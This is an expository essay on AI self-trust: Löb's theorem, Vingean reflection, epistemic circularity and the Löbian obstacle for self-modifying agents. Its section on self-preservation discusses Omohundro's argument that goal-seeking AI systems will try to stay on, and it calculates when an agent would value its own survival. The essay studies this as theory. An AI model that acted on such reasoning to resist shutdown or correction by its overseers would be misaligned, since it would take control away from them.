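# Can an expected-utility maximiser rationally trust its own reliability?

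## What it means for an agent to trust itself

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest average value, weighting each possible outcome by the probability the agent gives it. Economists and philosophers treat it as the standard model of rational choice, and much theoretical work on artificial agents also starts from it. Textbook versions of the model describe what the agent believes about the world and what it wants, but they usually leave out what it believes about its own judgement. An agent that lasts long enough needs such beliefs, because it will eventually have to decide whether to keep running, build another agent that reasons as it does, or leave a choice to its later self. The value of those options depends on how good its conclusions are. An agent that reasons by formal proof cannot in general prove that everything it concludes is true, and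 agents that reason in other ways have no such proof either. The question is how much an agent can rationally trust itself without that proof.

Suppose a courier can deliver a parcel by one of two roads. The back road is slow but always yields 75 units of utility. The motorway yields 100 if it is clear and the parcel arrives early, but 20 if it is jammed and the parcel arrives late. The courier thinks the motorway has a 0.8 probability of being clear, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. This is more than 75, so the courier takes the motorway. In general, an expected-utility maximiser computes the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o* for each action *a*, and takes the action with the largest sum. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is a number for how much it values that outcome.

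*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain why this picture leaves out the agent's own judgement. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game, can hold all of it in his mind, and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and she is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of it, so she can change herself. She therefore has to ask whether a change to herself would help. Real agents, human or artificial, are in Emmy's position.

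### Using one's reasoning and endorsing it

The courier did not need an opinion about its probability of 0.8 to use it. Suppose it now asks how often the motorway is clear on the days when it arrives at that figure. If the motorway is clear on only 60 per cent of those days, taking it is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, and the back road would have been the better choice. The two roads are worth the same if the motorway is clear on 68.75 per cent of those days, so the courier chose well if the true frequency is higher than that. If the courier believes that it is higher, it holds a belief about the reliability of its own estimates.

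Every agent uses its reasoning when it reaches a conclusion and acts on it. To endorse that reasoning, it must also judge that conclusions reached in this way are good enough to act on. An agent can use its reasoning without endorsing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out that even someone who knows he holds a belief can sensibly wonder whether he ought to hold it. The two are still related. The entry gives the example of a person who says that there is a cat in the distance and that she is severely near-sighted. Her claims don't contradict each other, but if she is relying only on her eyes, what she knows about them should have lowered her confidence that there is a cat. The case is awkward because she has only her own judgement with which to assess her judgement.

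Endorsement seems to matter when an agent can delegate its choice. If the courier can hand the choice of road to a colleague, the value of keeping the choice depends on how good the courier's judgement is, so the courier has to estimate that. A commenter on the essay *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, which asks how a reasoning system could express confidence in its own deductions, argued that endorsement adds nothing, because an agent that deduces the result of each option and picks the best already displays all the trust there is. This seems right if the courier's only options are roads.

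### Three things called self-trust

Writers on the subject mean different things by "self-trust", and results about one of them do not automatically carry over to the others.

In mathematical logic, the agent is or contains a formal system, and it concludes a statement by proving it. Trusting itself means proving the soundness schema, which consists of every sentence of the form "if this system proves S, then S", where S is any sentence the system can express. A system that met this absolute standard would have a guarantee, by its own reasoning, that it never proves a falsehood.

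For an agent with degrees of belief, self-trust usually means expecting its own probabilities to be accurate. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* gives one exact definition. An agent believes itself well calibrated about a claim A at a given time if, for every probability *p*, its probability for "I will then give A probability *p*, and A is true" equals *p* times its probability for "I will then give A probability *p*". For example, if the courier thinks there is an even chance that it will give probability 0.8 to the motorway being clear tomorrow, it should give probability 0.4 to both making that forecast and finding the motorway clear. Dividing by the probability of making the forecast gives the reflection principle, the rule that your probability for a claim, given that your later self will give it probability *p*, should be *p*.

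*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) proves theorems of this kind about a reasoner that learns by working out more and more mathematics. The reasoner's estimates today match what it expects those estimates to be tomorrow. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the same idea negatively by saying that the reasoner does not expect its future beliefs, on net, to be wrong in any particular direction.

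An agent can be accurate in this sense while knowing very little. If the motorway is clear on 70 per cent of days, a courier that gives a 0.7 probability of a clear motorway every morning, without checking the weather, is perfectly calibrated. A colleague who checks the weather first might be slightly miscalibrated and still choose better routes.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines the remaining sense of trust by what an agent would change. An agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if, given the opportunity, the first does not prefer to modify the second. Such trust is always relative to a particular range of possible modifications. The paper uses this definition in theorems about maximisers that could rewrite their own policies.

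An agent can have some of these kinds of trust and lack the others. The courier may expect its probabilities next year to be excellent and still want to modify its later self, if it also expects to have stopped caring about parcels by then. Or it may think its later judgement poor but leave it unmodified, because the only available replacement is worse. An agent that fails to prove the soundness schema can still be right nearly all the time, and expect to be. The impossibility results of logic rule out the first kind of trust but leave the other two at least partly open.

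### The universal argument

The soundness schema formalises the universal argument that, for every statement, if I conclude it, it is true.

An agent would want a universal argument that whatever it proves is true, because it could then accept conclusions in advance, such as those it will reach next week or those another copy of it is reaching elsewhere. For a sentence S it has already proved, "if I prove S, then S" is of no further use, because the agent already has S. Without the universal argument, it seems to have to check each new conclusion as it arrives, which removes the reason for leaving the work to someone else. People appear to hold something like this argument about themselves, although the version in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* is qualified: "things I believe are probably true."

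The argument also looks true. A mathematician can reason that the axioms of Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, are true and that its rules of inference preserve truth, so everything it proves is true. *Löb's theorem*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, remarks that proving the sentences of the soundness schema would massively increase our confidence in the system. But the mathematician is reasoning from outside the system, using a notion of truth for all of arithmetic that no formula of arithmetic can express, by a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski. The system can express provability, so the question is how much of the mathematician's argument still holds when truth is replaced by provability.

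The word "know" may add to the temptation. A basic principle of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, is that "if one knows A, then A is true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* warns against reading provability the same way, because the corresponding principle fails for provability.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and has axioms a computer could list. Kurt Gödel gave every sentence and proof in such a system a code number, which turns "There is a proof of S in T" into a statement about numbers that T can express. Write □S for that statement, T ⊢ S for "T proves S", T ⊬ S for "T does not prove S", and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

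Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), in words, is that T does not prove its own consistency. In symbols:

If T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

The sentence ¬□⊥ ("there is no proof of a contradiction") is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the instance of the soundness schema where S is ⊥. So Gödel's theorem shows that T does not prove this instance. It leaves open whether T proves most of the others. An agent might reasonably hope so, since a guarantee for nearly every sentence would be nearly as good as a guarantee for all of them.

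The answer came from an odd direction. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that means "I am provable", where Gödel had worked with one that means "I am not provable". Does T prove Henkin's sentence or not? Three years later Martin Löb settled the matter by proving something far more general. In words: if T proves "if I prove S, then S", then T already proves S. In symbols:

If T ⊢ □S → S, then T ⊢ S.

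T can also prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself, □(□S → S) → □S, where □S means that S is provable in T. Henkin's sentence is equivalent in T to its own provability, so T proves □S → S for that sentence and therefore proves the sentence. Gödel's second theorem also follows. When S is a contradiction, ⊥, the conditional □S → S is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which says that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves ⊥.

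Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* introduces the proof by letting S be the deliberately silly claim "I am Santa Claus". Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then I am Santa Claus." Suppose that L is provable. Then combining the proof of L with the fact that L is provable gives a proof of "I am Santa Claus". Now assume that whatever has a proof is true. It follows that I am Santa Claus. We have shown that if L is provable, then I am Santa Claus. This conditional is L itself, so we have proved L, and therefore I am Santa Claus.

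The self-reference in this argument is sound. Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies, for any S, a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". The rest of the formal proof needs only three facts about provability, the Löb conditions:

- (a) If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. Whatever T proves, T proves that it proves.
- (b) T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Proofs chain together, and T can verify this.
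- (c) T ⊢ □A → □□A. Condition (a) holds inside T as well.

Assume that T ⊢ □S → S. Then T proves each of the following lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → S), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(L → (□L → S)), from the left-to-right half of line 1, by (a).
3. □L → □(□L → S), from line 2 by (b).
4. □(□L → S) → (□□L → □S), by (b) again.
5. □L → (□□L → □S), from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → □□L, by (c).
7. □L → □S, from lines 5 and 6.
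8. □S → S, by assumption.
9. □L → S, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from line 9 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
11. □L, from line 10 by (a).
12. S, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every S, true or false. The assumption enters only at line 8, and everything after it is routine. So the step from "provable" to "true" is what lets the Santa Claus argument reach its false conclusion, although it looks like the most innocent step.

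Arbital also explains how that step can fail. The statement □S means that some number codes a proof of S. But the axioms of arithmetic allow unintended interpretations with extra, "nonstandard" numbers larger than all the ordinary ones, and such a number might make □S true without coding a real proof. So T cannot in general infer S from □S alone.

This is close to the worst possible result for the universal argument. A system T that proved every instance of the soundness schema, "if T proves S, then S", would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. If T is consistent, it proves only the instances where it can already prove S, so the guarantee is redundant. A stronger system may well prove that T is sound, but it cannot prove its own soundness. This is the source of the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a proof-based agent has in approving a successor that reasons with the same full system.

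None of this is evidence that T is unreliable. Everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true of the natural numbers, and Löb's theorem applies to it all the same. An agent that learns the theorem has no reason to think worse of its arithmetic. It has learned that one kind of support for its arithmetic, a proof from within, is unavailable to sound and unsound systems alike. (An inconsistent system does prove its own soundness, along with everything else, so the proof would be worth little even where one could have it.)

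It is less clear how far the result applies to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to them. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* suggests, without claiming a proof, that Löb's argument can still apply if the agent believes itself exactly calibrated and allows itself to be certain of things, because it is then committed to "if I give A probability 1, then A is true". The two positions are compatible if certainty is the source of the problem. In reply to a comment, the essay's author suggests that never giving anything probability 1 may be enough to avoid it. The courier could follow that rule and still choose its road, since the choice only needed a probability above 0.69.

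### Trusting what one cannot predict

In most cases of interest, an agent does not know exactly what its later self will do, so it needs general arguments about itself because it cannot assess each future action separately. A strong chess player facing a beginner expects to win, but she cannot write out her moves beforehand because they depend on the beginner's replies and on thinking she has not done yet. *Vingean reflection*, a page on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, gives the example of a player deciding whether to think for one more minute. The player cannot predict those thoughts without already having them, but it would stop thinking if it believed that they would be aimed at losing the game.

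The requirement behind the example is the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor by reasoning about it in general terms, without predicting its particular actions. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write a convincing story about a human of greatly amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains the reasoning using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they had to give up predicting its moves. They ran it because they understood how it searched through possible continuations and had good reason to think the search aimed at winning.

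LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that someone can reasonably be confident of a result without knowing the moves that will produce it. Imagine an observer who has no idea what Deep Blue will do next and gives each of its 20 legal moves a probability of 5 per cent. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the forecast of who will win is very different. A surprising move by Deep Blue suggests that it found something good which the observer missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer's confidence in Deep Blue must therefore come from knowledge of how it selects moves.

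Only an observer who cannot trace every line of play to its end can hold this combination of beliefs. The ideal agent of classical decision theory can trace them all, because it knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant note that for such an agent, knowing that its future actions will be rational is the same as knowing in advance which actions they will be. A reader of the Arbital page similarly objected that, given enough time, one could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and predict every move. That is true, and it shows that the principle is about agents with limited time. The principle also does not apply in very simple games, where everyone already knows the best play. The ordinary case is closer to Demski and Garrabrant's example of a driver who plans a route through a new city and works out the details on the way.

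The Vingean principle and Löb's theorem are in tension. An agent that cannot list its later conclusions has to trust them on general grounds. The most general ground would be a proof that whatever it concludes is true, but a consistent proof-based agent cannot prove this about itself. Weaker general grounds are still available, such as the chess player's record against beginners, or the courier's record over a year of mornings when it assigned 0.8 to the motorway.

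Whether grounds like these are enough depends first on what the agent needs to believe about itself. The courier needs a fairly modest belief, that the motorway is clear more than about 69 per cent of the time on days when it arrives at a probability of 0.8. Other choices may require a stronger belief or a different kind of belief. A second question is what could support the belief, given that the agent reads its own record with the same judgement whose quality is in question. A third is when the agent should give up the belief. A courier that learns its traffic map is ten years out of date has a reason to distrust the 0.8, but it still has whatever led it to that figure.

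## An agent deciding whether to keep itself running

The courier can choose between two roads without any view of its own reliability, but it needs one to decide whether to keep making such choices at all. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, posed a simple version of this problem in 2011 in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*. He imagined an artificial agent with a complete description of its fixed environment, including itself, so everything it needs to know is a mathematical statement. It decides what to do by using a deduction engine to prove such statements. Running the engine takes energy that the agent could use for other things. Christiano asked why the agent shouldn't replace it with a device that uses less energy and labels statements true or false pseudo-randomly.

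### Deduce or guess

Ideally the engine would settle the matter by proving that it is useful. Christiano used a choice between two boxes to explain why it can't. Suppose the engine proves that opening box B would kill the agent and that opening box A would yield a nickel, so the agent opens A. Now suppose the agent first has to decide whether to use the engine for choices between boxes or to guess and save the energy. In Christiano's analysis, calling the engine useful here means claiming that if the engine concludes that A is better than B, then A is better. By Löb's theorem, an engine that proves this claim also proves that A is better, whatever the boxes contain. The agent would also want the matching claim about box B, and an engine that proved both claims would conclude that each box is better than the other.

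The commenter who thought that endorsement adds nothing to deducing consequences was thinking of this case. He argued that replacing the engine would make the agent's later decisions pseudo-random, which would almost never give the best result, so the agent would almost never replace it. When Christiano answered with the example of the two boxes, the commenter asked why an agent may simply deduce consequences when the choice is "A or B", but must first establish that its engine is useful when the choice is "deduce or guess". He also asked exactly when an agent must deduce usefulness.

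The answer seems to depend on whether the agent can work out now what it will choose later. If it already has a description of the boxes, it can prove that it would open A and get the nickel if it used the engine, and would die half the time if it guessed. This comparison uses no general premise about the engine, so the commenter is right about this case. However, by then the agent has solved the problem it was deciding whether to solve, and has spent the energy.

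Now suppose that the agent will not learn what the boxes contain until next year. It can still prove that guessing would pick the better box half the time. But like the chess player who cannot write out her moves beforehand, it cannot foresee its choices, so to value the engine it needs a general belief that the engine's conclusions are true, or true often enough. The agent deduces consequences in both cases, as the commenter wanted, but in this one a belief about its own reliability is among the premises. Christiano's assumption of a fully known environment favours the commenter, because an agent with a full description of its environment and unlimited time could work out every later choice in advance.

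Another reader pointed out that the engine can prove the random device outputs falsehoods but cannot prove this about itself, so the random device is "clearly at least as bad". Christiano agreed, but replied that deduction takes energy. The engine has to be better than guessing by enough to justify the energy it uses. A proof of soundness would show this, but an estimate of how often the engine is right could too.

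### What survival is worth

Suppose the agent will face 100 two-way choices that it cannot foresee. A right choice is worth 1 unit of utility and a wrong one costs 1. Running the engine for the whole series costs 20. If the agent chooses rightly a fraction *r* of the time, keeping the engine has an expected value of

100*r* − 100(1 − *r*) − 20 = 200*r* − 120.

A free random guesser gets half the choices right and averages zero. An agent that switches itself off makes no choices and also gets zero. The engine beats both if *r* is above 0.6. It is worth 40 at a reliability of 0.8 but −10 at 0.55, so an engine can be better than chance and still not be worth running. The agent doesn't have to know *r* exactly, because the formula is linear and only the average of its estimates matters. If it thinks 0.7 and 0.9 are equally likely, it should value its survival at 40, just as if it were sure of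 0.8.

This belief is far weaker than a belief in soundness, since the agent can hold it while expecting to make 20 or 30 mistakes. But a single figure for reliability doesn't show whether those mistakes are correlated. A reader of Christiano's essay objected that someone who overrates one piece of evidence for God will probably overrate the next in the same way, and will end up with what looks like overwhelming evidence. If an agent treats ten worthless observations as independent and reads each as favouring a claim by two to one, together they will appear to favour it by about a thousand to one.

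Good calibration on each claim separately does not rule this out. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.9 to each of two claims and is right about nine-tenths of such claims. Both claims are false 1 per cent of the time if its errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if the same mistake causes both errors. Christiano replied that an agent could express the difference by assigning a probability to statements such as "I believe A and B, but neither is true."

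To see how this affects survival, suppose the agent puts its reliability at 0.8, except for a 5 per cent chance of a systematic error, such as a false assumption that enters into all its deductions. Without the error, its choices bring in 60 before running costs, which contributes 0.95 × 60 = 57 to the expected value. If the error makes all 100 choices wrong at the ordinary price, it costs 100 in total, and its contribution is −0.05 × 100 = −5. The value of staying on is then

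57 − 5 − 20 = 32.

If the error costs 2,000 in total, perhaps because each wrong choice makes the next one worse, the value is

57 − 100 − 20 = −63,

and switching off is better.

If the error makes every choice wrong, the agent's average reliability is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 in both calculations. Putting 0.76 into the original formula gives 32, which is correct if each mistake causes a fixed loss. The correlation between mistakes matters when a long run of them causes a greater loss than the same number of separate ones. An agent with a reliability of 0.76 and independent errors would get more than half of its 100 choices wrong in fewer than one in a million such series, while the agent with the possible systematic error would do so in about one in 20. At a 5 per cent probability of systematic error, the agent should stay on only if the total loss from the error would be less than 740. If the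 loss would be 2,000, it should stay on only if the probability is below about 1.9 per cent.

The agent might also look for the error before deciding. A perfect test would let it run only if it is sound, which is worth 0.95 × 40 = 38. An agent that expects −63 from running should therefore be willing to accept a loss of up to 38 to use such a test, rather than switch off without testing.

### Self-preservation depends on the estimate

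A well-known argument holds that almost any capable goal-seeking system will try to preserve itself. Stephen Omohundro (2008) included self-protection among the "drives" he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a system whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on.

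This argument is convincing partly because playing chess badly does no harm. If a good game is worth something, a bad game is worth nothing and electricity is free, the robot loses nothing by staying on, however badly it plays. A robot whose mistakes could leave things worse than if it had done nothing has reason to stay on only if it expects to do more good than harm. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes this condition explicit. It says that a system built to maximise the number of paperclips has a strong incentive to preserve itself, assuming it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips if it were destroyed.

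The agent in their mathematical model cannot fail this condition, because by definition it takes the best strategy open to it. They argue that resources never harm such an agent, since resources only add to what it can do. This doesn't follow for an agent that makes mistakes, because extra resources may increase the loss caused by a systematic error from 100 to 2,000.

The condition probably holds for most competent agents, so Omohundro's conclusion may be right in most cases. An agent that considers itself unreliable also has better options than switching off, if it can find the fault. Omohundro's later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that such systems will want precise models of their own designs and will treat any irrationality as an opportunity for improvement. But the motive to survive comes from the agent's estimate of its reliability, correct or not, so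 an agent with an undetected systematic error has the same reason to protect itself as a sound agent with the same estimate.

### A record that the agent marks itself

An estimate of 0.8 would most naturally come from the agent's record. The agent could count how many of its past 100 choices were right, but it might have no way to judge them except by using the same engine that made them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* illustrates this difficulty with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's car has a very reliable fuel gauge, but she does not know this. When the gauge reads "full", she trusts it, so she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge was right on this occasion. After many such occasions, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, without ever checking the tank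 in any other way.

Vogel calls this bootstrapping and regards it as illegitimate. His target is reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. Every process Roxanne used was in fact reliable, so reliabilism implies that she has learned that her gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem extends to any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable, because such a theory seems to make knowledge of the source's reliability too easy to get.

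Roxanne could have checked her fuel gauge with a dipstick, but William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) considers sources of belief that nobody can check from outside. Suppose we collect a large sample of beliefs based on the senses, find that 97 per cent of them are true, and conclude that sense perception is reliable. To find out whether someone was right to believe that there was a goldfinch outside the window, we have to use perception again, by looking ourselves, asking someone else to look, or examining a photograph. We also can't establish that perception is reliable by pointing to the events it lets us predict, because we use perception to find out whether the predictions came true.

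This argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its premises do not include the conclusion that perception is reliable. But anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on perception in practice. Alston called this epistemic circularity, and he called a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability takes premises from the source itself. He thought memory and reasoning were plausibly basic too. The courier's traffic forecasts are not basic, since the courier can check them by driving down the motorway. The problem arises for an agent that wants to assess all of its judgement at once.

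Even so, an agent can learn something by checking its own answers. If it answers each of a large number of two-way questions twice, with an independent chance of random error each time, its two answers will agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)², where *r* is its reliability. For a random guesser this is 0.5. If the agent finds that its answers agree 68 per cent of the time, it can conclude that *r* is 0.8 or 0.2. It can therefore tell, without outside help, that it isn't just guessing. But it can't tell whether it is usually right or usually wrong, because an agent that was always wrong would also agree with itself every time.

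Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction between random and systematic error. Some hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Cohen pointed out that beliefs about one's own reliability seem to fail this condition, because we would accept a circular argument for the reliability of our senses even if they were unreliable. Alvin Goldman suggested that the relevant alternative to reliable vision is vision that errs at random, which would produce so many inconsistent beliefs that we would notice. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the closer alternative may be vision that errs systematically, in which case we would not notice the errors.

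If the agent with a 5 per cent chance of systematic error would pass its own checks just as easily with the error as without it, passing them is no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 5 per cent however many it passes. An outside check can provide evidence. Suppose the agent answers a question with a known answer, which it would get right with probability 0.8 if it is sound and 0.2 if it has the error. A right answer reduces the probability of an error from 1 in 20 to 1 in 77. If the error would mean a loss of 2,000, the value of staying on rises from −63 to about 13. A wrong answer would raise the probability of an error to about 17 per cent. The agent still has to read the result correctly, so Alston's point about the photograph applies here too, although an error that spoils its deductions about boxes may well leave it able to read a mark.

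### Trust without a non-circular defence

One response to bootstrapping would be to require an agent to know that a source is reliable before it learns anything from that source. For basic sources, this leads to an old sceptical problem, the problem of the criterion. To know which sources are reliable, we would first have to know which beliefs are true, and vice versa. An agent that accepted the requirement would have no estimate of *r*, so it could not calculate the value of staying on. It also could not treat switching off as the safe default, because it would need to trust its reasoning to reach that conclusion.

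Alston rejected the demand, arguing that if the right experience justifies a belief only when one is also justified in thinking such beliefs reliable, then the two together should need a further justification of the same kind, and so on without end. Some condition has to be enough by itself, and it may as well be the first one. Suppose, then, that someone is justified in believing what her senses present to her as long as she has no overriding reason against it. She can use her perceptual beliefs as premises and come to be justified in believing that perception is reliable. The argument would not move somebody who truly doubted her senses, but it could still help a person who relies on them in practice and wonders whether she has adequate reasons to do so.

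In later work Alston was less satisfied with this result. A crystal-ball gazer can also say that if the practice is reliable, its record will show it, so this reasoning doesn't distinguish practices worth trusting from the rest. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* builds on his remarks and argues that his tolerance of circular arguments has worse consequences than he thought. Reliabilism leaves the agent in much the same position. A sound agent and one with a hidden error may keep identical records and both arrive at an estimate of 0.8. Reliabilism implies that only the sound agent's estimate is justified, but neither agent can use this to find out which one it is.

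Other philosophers have tried to explain why trust could be reasonable before any record exists. Richard Foley argued that people can reasonably trust their faculties without a non-circular defence of them, provided that their opinions stand up to their own critical scrutiny. Crispin Wright argued that we have an "entitlement" to assume that our senses are reliable, a justification we do not have to earn with evidence. He wrote that inquiry has to start from some presuppositions, and that anyone who refused to make any would end in "cognitive paralysis". Duncan Pritchard objected that this seems to show that the assumption is practical without giving any reason to think it true. Alston at one time gave an openly practical defence, arguing that we have no alternative to ways of forming beliefs that we could give up only with extreme difficulty, if at all.

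These practical arguments are weaker for Christiano's agent than for a person. People cannot stop forming beliefs, but the agent can replace its engine or switch itself off. In the example, switching off has a value of zero, so paralysis is better than running with a value of −63. An agent entitled to presume that its reasoning generally works also still needs to know whether *r* is above 0.6 and how likely a systematic error is. Entitlement seems more useful as a starting point for collecting evidence than as an answer to whether the agent should keep running.

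Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question about how well the brain works and on which sorts of problems. He sees no alternative to using his current mind to answer it, since even trusting a computer program instead would be his own decision. But he distinguishes this from declaring an assumption beyond question, because he can keep examining his mind and may find faults in it.

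To explain why some circular arguments are worthless, Yudkowsky imagined a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams." The sheet is declared true by its own text, but there is no plausible account of how the correct mass could have got onto it. Natural selection provides such an account for the brain, since it would have removed creatures whose reasoning was hopelessly unsuited to the world, though Yudkowsky added that it shaped brains for life on the savanna and not for mathematics. An artificial agent could perhaps examine how its designers built and tested it. This would give it useful evidence about systematic error, because it might reveal a design mistake that the agent's own checks could not detect.

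Yudkowsky also described minds that this method could not help. They believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they keep using assumptions that never work, they reply that the assumptions have never worked before. If outside marking showed such an agent 100 failures, it would only become more confident of success. Yudkowsky, who wrote that "there is no argument that you can explain to a rock," accepted that a record is evidence only for an agent that already learns from experience in roughly the right way, and that no record can establish this from nothing.

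### When the source of belief reports against itself

The agent could also conclude that it should not trust itself. In a 2013 online discussion, one participant described a machine that maximises expected utility according to judgements from a box, O. One day O outputs "don't trust O". The machine keeps acting on O's judgements because it is programmed to, but it now doubts that it will do a good job. The participant expected it to work to replace itself.

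The other participant did not see why it should. If the machine consults O as one source among several, it can give O less weight and use another source. If O's judgements are the machine's beliefs, the message lowers the utility the machine expects, but a lower expectation is not by itself a reason to act differently. The first participant replied that the interesting case is the one where O generates the beliefs, and that O can then compare the current machine with a new one whose beliefs come from a different box, O′. Both agreed that if O rates O′ much more highly, the machine will quickly make the change.

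With the earlier figures, the machine's best choice depends heavily on its alternatives. If O estimates its own reliability at 0.65, staying on is worth 10, so the machine should continue unless it has a better option. If O′ has a reliability of 0.8 and the same running cost, it is worth 40, so the machine should replace O as long as the change costs less than 30. If O estimates its own reliability at 0.55 and no replacement is available, the machine should switch off. If O expects to be right only 20 per cent of the time, the machine could run O and do the opposite of what it recommends, which would also be worth 40. When there are only two options, a source that is usually wrong is more useful than one that is right half the time, provided the machine knows which it has.

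There is a limit to what O can coherently conclude about itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "anti-experts" about a claim, who believe it when it is false or fail to believe it when it is true. Roy Sorensen showed that someone who is consistent and knows exactly what she believes cannot believe that she is an anti-expert about a particular claim. If O believes that box A is better and knows that it believes this, it cannot conclude that it is wrong about the boxes without changing its mind. But O can predict without contradiction that most of its judgements next year will be wrong, because it has not made them yet. The machine can therefore use O to predict that O will be unreliable, and then act on that prediction.

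Whether it should depends on how O reached its verdict. If the verdict rests on outside marks, O may be able to read them correctly even if it chooses badly between boxes. If O has only consulted its general sense of how well it reasons, a fault in that reasoning could have produced both the verdict and its preference for O′. O also cannot restore trust in itself by reviewing its own record. Michael Bergmann has argued that once we have a reason to doubt a source, beliefs from that source cannot remove the doubt, because they are in doubt too.

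## A logical agent building a near-copy of itself

The machine that compared box O with box O′ needed only an estimate of how reliable each box was. A stricter agent might act only on proofs. Before building a successor, such an agent must prove that doing so will achieve its goal. The obvious way of proving this fails even when the successor is almost identical to the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 manuscript, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. "Tiling" means that a property, here the rule of acting only on proofs, persists through successive versions of an agent because no version chooses to remove it.

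Their agent reasons in a formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic. It has a goal G, which it either achieves or doesn't, and it takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves G. One possible action is building another agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that such agents are not utility-maximisers. They never compare how good the results of two actions would be, so any action that provably achieves the goal is as acceptable as any other. This simpler rule makes it easier to find the step where the agent's approval of the new agent fails.

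### Where the approval fails

Suppose the goal is for a parcel to arrive, and the proposed successor is a copy of the agent with a faster method of sorting addresses. The successor also reasons in T and follows the same rule. Write D(*a*) for "the successor takes action *a*" and, as before, □ for provability in T. The parent can read the successor's program, so it might argue as follows:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. For every *a*, D(*a*) → □(D(*a*) → G).
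2. What T proves about the successor's actions is true. For every *a*, □(D(*a*) → G) → (D(*a*) → G).
3. So every action the successor takes achieves the goal. For every *a*, D(*a*) → G.
4. If I build the successor, it will take some action.
5. So if I build the successor, the goal will be achieved.

The parent can prove line 1 by inspecting the program. It may also be able to prove line 4, for example if the successor can always fall back on a slow but guaranteed method. Lines 3 and 5 follow by ordinary logic. Line 2 is the problem, because it consists of instances of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves the instance for an action *a* only if it already proves D(*a*) → G. The parent would therefore have to check every action the successor might take, which defeats the purpose of building it and violates the Vingean principle.

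If T did prove line 2 for every action, then by Löb's theorem it would prove D(*a*) → G for every action, including throwing the parcel in a river. The successor could find that proof, and its rule would then allow it to throw the parcel in the river.

The parent would act on any of these proofs if it found them itself, without first proving its own soundness. Oddly, it needs a proof of its own soundness to approve a copy that would do the same work.

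### Successors that trust less

The parent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, T+2 be T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T+3 can prove line 2 for a successor that reasons in T+2. That successor can approve one that reasons in T+1, which can approve one that reasons in T. The agent that reasons in T cannot approve another agent that reasons in T, so the chain stops there or continues with weaker systems.

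Starting with a stronger system makes the chain of successors longer, but still finite. An agent whose system includes the soundness schema for T+*n* for every finite *n* could approve a successor at any finite level, but it would have to choose one, and only finitely many levels would remain below that. A chain starting from any higher infinite level is also finite, because mathematicians rank such systems by ordinals, and every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

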